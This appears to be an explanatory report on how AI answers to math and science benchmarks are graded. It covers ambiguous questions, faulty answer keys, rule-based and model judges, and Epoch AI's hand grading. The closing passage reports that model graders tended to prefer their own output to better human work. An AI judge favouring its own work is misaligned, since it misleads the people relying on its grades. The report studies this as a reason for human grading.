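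Referees' verdicts can be uncertain too. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved "six or seven" of the ten problems, because some proofs were so close to the boundary for minor revisions. Its developers count six in *ProofCouncil* (2026). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used the referee reports to build a test for automatic graders. It left out the system with the most errors and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of the original 39.

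The next round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong proofs could receive negative scores for correctness, while blank submissions and openly partial results received zero. If a wrong proof loses as much as a right one gains, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The penalty discourages convincing guesses that take experts a long time to refute.

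ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling these results with those from June, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

The separate scores also show that writing quality is a weak guide to correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that nine of ProofCouncil's ten proofs were correct, but a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition. At least two correct proofs were therefore poorly written, and a judge that rated only clarity would have marked them down.

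## How does grading differ in physics, chemistry and other sciences?

Many science problems also end in an answer that a program can compare with a key. But the answer often depends on choices that a counting problem doesn't involve, such as which effects to neglect, which units to use and how far to round. When the question leaves these choices open, two careful solvers can reach different numbers and both be right.

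### One question, two defensible answers

Suppose an exam question gives the air pressure at sea level as 101.3 kilopascals (kPa) and the temperature there as 15 °C, and asks for the pressure at 5,000 meters. The answer depends on the temperature of the air in between, which the question doesn't give.

An introductory physics course would usually assume the same temperature at every height. The pressure is then

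p = p₀ × exp(−Mgh / RT),

where p₀ is the pressure at sea level, M the mass of one mole of air, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height, R the gas constant and T the sea-level temperature in kelvin. This gives 56.0 kPa. A meteorologist would assume that air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometer. With L for that rate, the pressure is

p = p₀ × (1 − Lh / T)^(Mg / RL),

which gives 54.0 kPa. The second answer is closer to the real atmosphere, but the first uses only what the question provides.

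The two answers differ by a little under 4%. A checker with a tolerance of 1% accepts only the one in its key. A tolerance of 5% accepts both, but also some mistakes. If the key is 56.0 kPa, it would accept 57.1 kPa, which a solver gets by assuming constant temperature and wrongly using the molar mass of pure nitrogen. Stating the temperature assumption in the question is better, because the tolerance then has to cover only rounding. The checker also has to convert units, since 560 hectopascals and 0.553 atmospheres both equal 56.0 kPa.

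Answers that use different conventions can differ by more than any sensible tolerance. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges, that asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without saying whether the formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

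Some questions also need an assumption from engineering practice. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about how long a material survives repeated loading. The answer key was based on a limit of 10 million cycles, but 1 million is equally standard.

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that solvers in theoretical physics often leave the accuracy of an approximation unstated. Question writers can prevent disputes by specifying the approximation. One problem in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asks where a small body stays at rest relative to two larger ones, with the instruction to keep only terms up to the first power of a mass ratio α. The answer key is −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the larger bodies. Without that instruction, a solver who also kept the α² term would have a more accurate answer that didn't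 match the key.

### How science benchmarks check answers

PHYBench has 500 physics problems, up to olympiad level, that each end in a formula. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, give partial credit for formulas that are nearly correct. Their program writes both formulas as trees of symbols and operations and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. With r for the number of edits divided by the size of the key's tree, the score is

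100 if r = 0; 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6; otherwise 0.

If the answer key's tree has 20 parts and the solver gets one coefficient wrong, r is 0.05 and the score is 55. Partial credit makes small differences between models easier to detect. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems scored this way distinguish models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong.

But a small difference in the formula can come from a serious mistake in the physics. The program deducts the same amount for a wrong sign whether the solver miscopied it or misunderstood the direction of a force. It can also fail to recognize equivalent formulas. Ansari and colleagues found that it gave a score of 0 to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.

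For problems with several numerical answers, *PhysMent* (2026) gives partial credit for the share within a tolerance. GPT-5.5 passed 50.0% of problems and averaged 58.3% with partial credit, while GLM-5 passed 45.2% but averaged 35.1%. Partial credit can't be lower than an all-or-nothing score for the same answers, so the two scores must measure different things. The paper attributes GLM-5's lower partial-credit score to it often getting the final value right but missing intermediate ones.

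TPBench requires each answer to be a Python function. A program runs this function alongside the correct one and compares their outputs rather than their formulas, so equivalent forms pass automatically. Each problem either fixes the system of units or makes the constants of nature inputs to the function. TPBench's 57 problems range from undergraduate exercises to steps in a research paper.

Chung and colleagues also had a language model give each full solution a letter grade. Of the 1,070 solutions it gave an A, 190 (17.8%) failed the automatic check. Some of these may have had a correct formula but a coding mistake, but the grader was unreliable on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. TPBench's published scores are from February 2025, when o3-mini solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and only a few at research level.

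FrontierScience, from OpenAI, covers physics, chemistry and biology and grades its two parts differently. The 100 published olympiad problems have short answers, which are numbers or formulas in physics and chemistry and usually phrases in biology. GPT-5 grades answers to the 60 research problems using a 10-point marking scheme for each problem. In one chemistry problem, a solution earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives little control over certain positions in a molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits in general terms.

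In January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part. The research problems are harder, but the scoring also contributes to the gap, because a research solution passes only if it earns at least 7 of 10 points. A model that earned 6 points on every research problem would score 0%. A solution with a wrong conclusion can still pass if the conclusion is worth 3 points or fewer. The problem-writing guidelines require that GPT-5's marks not differ meaningfully from human marks, but this is weaker evidence that the two agree than a published agreement rate would be.

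### What experts found when they checked the grades

Ansari and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol answer 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. Physicists then examined the 250 questions where the benchmarks' graders had rejected its answers. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns show the model's average accuracy in separate runs before and after the corrections.

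| Benchmark | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases. The strictness of the rule-based graders in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics did far more damage here than strict grading usually does in mathematics. To correct the scores, the researchers removed the faulty questions and had a language model compare the remaining answers with the key.

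The scores rose for different reasons on the two benchmarks. On PHYBench, the average number of accepted answers went from 26.5 out of 100 to about 78 out of 87, so better grading explains most of the gain. On HLE-Physics, it went from about 96 out of 202 to 91 out of 116, so the whole rise came from removing 86 questions and is only as reliable as the decision to remove them. The physicists examined only questions that the model had apparently failed, so if the model's answer matched a wrong key, the question stayed in and counted as a success.

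When two physicists reviewed the same question, they agreed on the cause of the rejection 71% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, and they agreed on whether the model was at fault 89% of the time. They had seen an AI's preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

Some errors in the answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam are beyond dispute. One key gave −√2 for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, when the correct answer was 2 − √2. But estimates of how many of the exam's questions are faulty depend on what reviewers count as a fault. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of 99 physics keys were wrong or unphysical. Of the 90 questions set aside for their main study, they dropped 11 as ill-posed or ambiguous and corrected the keys of 14 others, or 28% in total. Ansari and colleagues put the corresponding figure at 43%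 or more, but they included multiple-choice questions, which Yeadon and colleagues had left out.

Ansari and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised the exam systematically but left a set of disputed questions for others to resolve.

CritPt's official answers are secret, so the Yale team solved 56 of its 70 challenges itself. GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score on all 70 was 32.3%, but it matched the team's answers 82.6% of the time before the team changed any questions. Even if it failed the other 14, it would score 66% overall. The official grading therefore probably rejects many correct answers. However, each challenge had only one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, so a reviewer and the model could have made the same mistake.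 After the team repaired 19 questions and removed two, the model scored 87.5%.

Some of the model's remaining errors would be hard to spot from the derivation. The answer to one question was the sum of three numbers associated with particle diagrams. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals and got about 0.09 instead of 192. A judge that checked each calculation without rereading the question could easily pass this solution, but comparing the answer with the key exposes the error.

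### Separate marks for the answer and the reasoning

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how often a wrong answer comes with reasoning that supports it. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage added to the question. The judge, Grok 4.3, saw the correct answer and a worked solution, and gave separate yes-or-no marks for the answer, the presence of an explanation, the reasoning, and whether the answer followed from that reasoning. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation.

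| Mark | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 13 points, but the share of answers that followed from the reasoning barely changed. With the passage present, at least 35% of responses gave a wrong answer that followed from the reasoning. A grader that checked only whether an explanation was present and supported the answer would have missed nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

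A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with the first on answer correctness 97.6% of the time. Both judges had the answer key, so this doesn't show how well they would agree without it. The reasoning mark is less certain than the answer mark, because a valid alternative method might not match the worked solution.

Combining separate marks into one score can hide what changed. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), people marked answers to 50 statistics questions from 0 to 5. Correctness made up 40% of the total, explanation 35% and reasoning 25%. Further training raised one small model's combined score by 14%. Its correctness score rose by 35%, from 2.5 to 3.4, but its explanation score rose only from 3.56 to 3.65.

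All five model versions in that comparison scored higher for explanation and reasoning than for correctness. The human markers agreed with one another more closely on correctness than on the other two, which made up 60% of the combined score.

### Do findings from mathematics carry over?

In physics, the answer key helps judges much as it does in mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues had eight judges look for errors in 237 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Average balanced accuracy was 0.64 without the answer and 0.80 with it. Fable 5, the best judge, scored 0.84 without the answer.

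The improvement was in flawed solutions with wrong answers, where the judges' detection rate rose by 30 points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the rate fell by 8 points (95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). There were only 24 of these solutions, but they show no sign that knowing the answer helped judges check the reasoning.

Seven judges flagged flawed solutions 39 percentage points less often when the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one than when they gave no answer key. Judges passed 55% of the lot even among solutions whose first error they had previously located exactly. Fable 5's detection rate fell from 83% to 19%.

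The researchers also gave the judges wrong answer keys for sound solutions. The judges flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the correct key, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step before the conclusion. A judge can therefore invent a flaw in the reasoning to explain why a solution disagrees with the key, which is a serious risk when many keys are wrong.

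How well judges grade also depends on the kind of work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with human markers. On 1,922 answers to structured physics questions, the models' marks had a rank correlation above 0.6 with human marks, even when the models had no solution to consult. The correlation was above 0.83 on 1,400 scientific plots and close to zero on essays. Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not help them tell better essays from worse ones. The structured answers all came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so judges may find it harder to catch the subtler mistakes of current models.

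There is little evidence for chemistry, biology and medicine. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of long solutions in which experts marked the errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. On some sets, experts were better at finding errors than the best models of the time. Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether models trained to grade mathematical steps can also find errors in fields such as medicine and biology, where reasoning is less clearly divided into steps. Their collection focuses on errors serious enough to make the conclusion wrong, so it can't show how often right answers in these fields rest on bad reasoning.

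### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Much scientific work has no answer key, so people have to grade it against a professional standard. Epoch AI graded AI models this way on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

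*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, so even an average of 82% left important requirements unmet.

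The 17-point gap may reflect abilities that benchmarks miss, but it comes from one organization's tasks and its staff's judgment, so other work could produce a different gap. Replacing the human graders with models would have been risky because the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.
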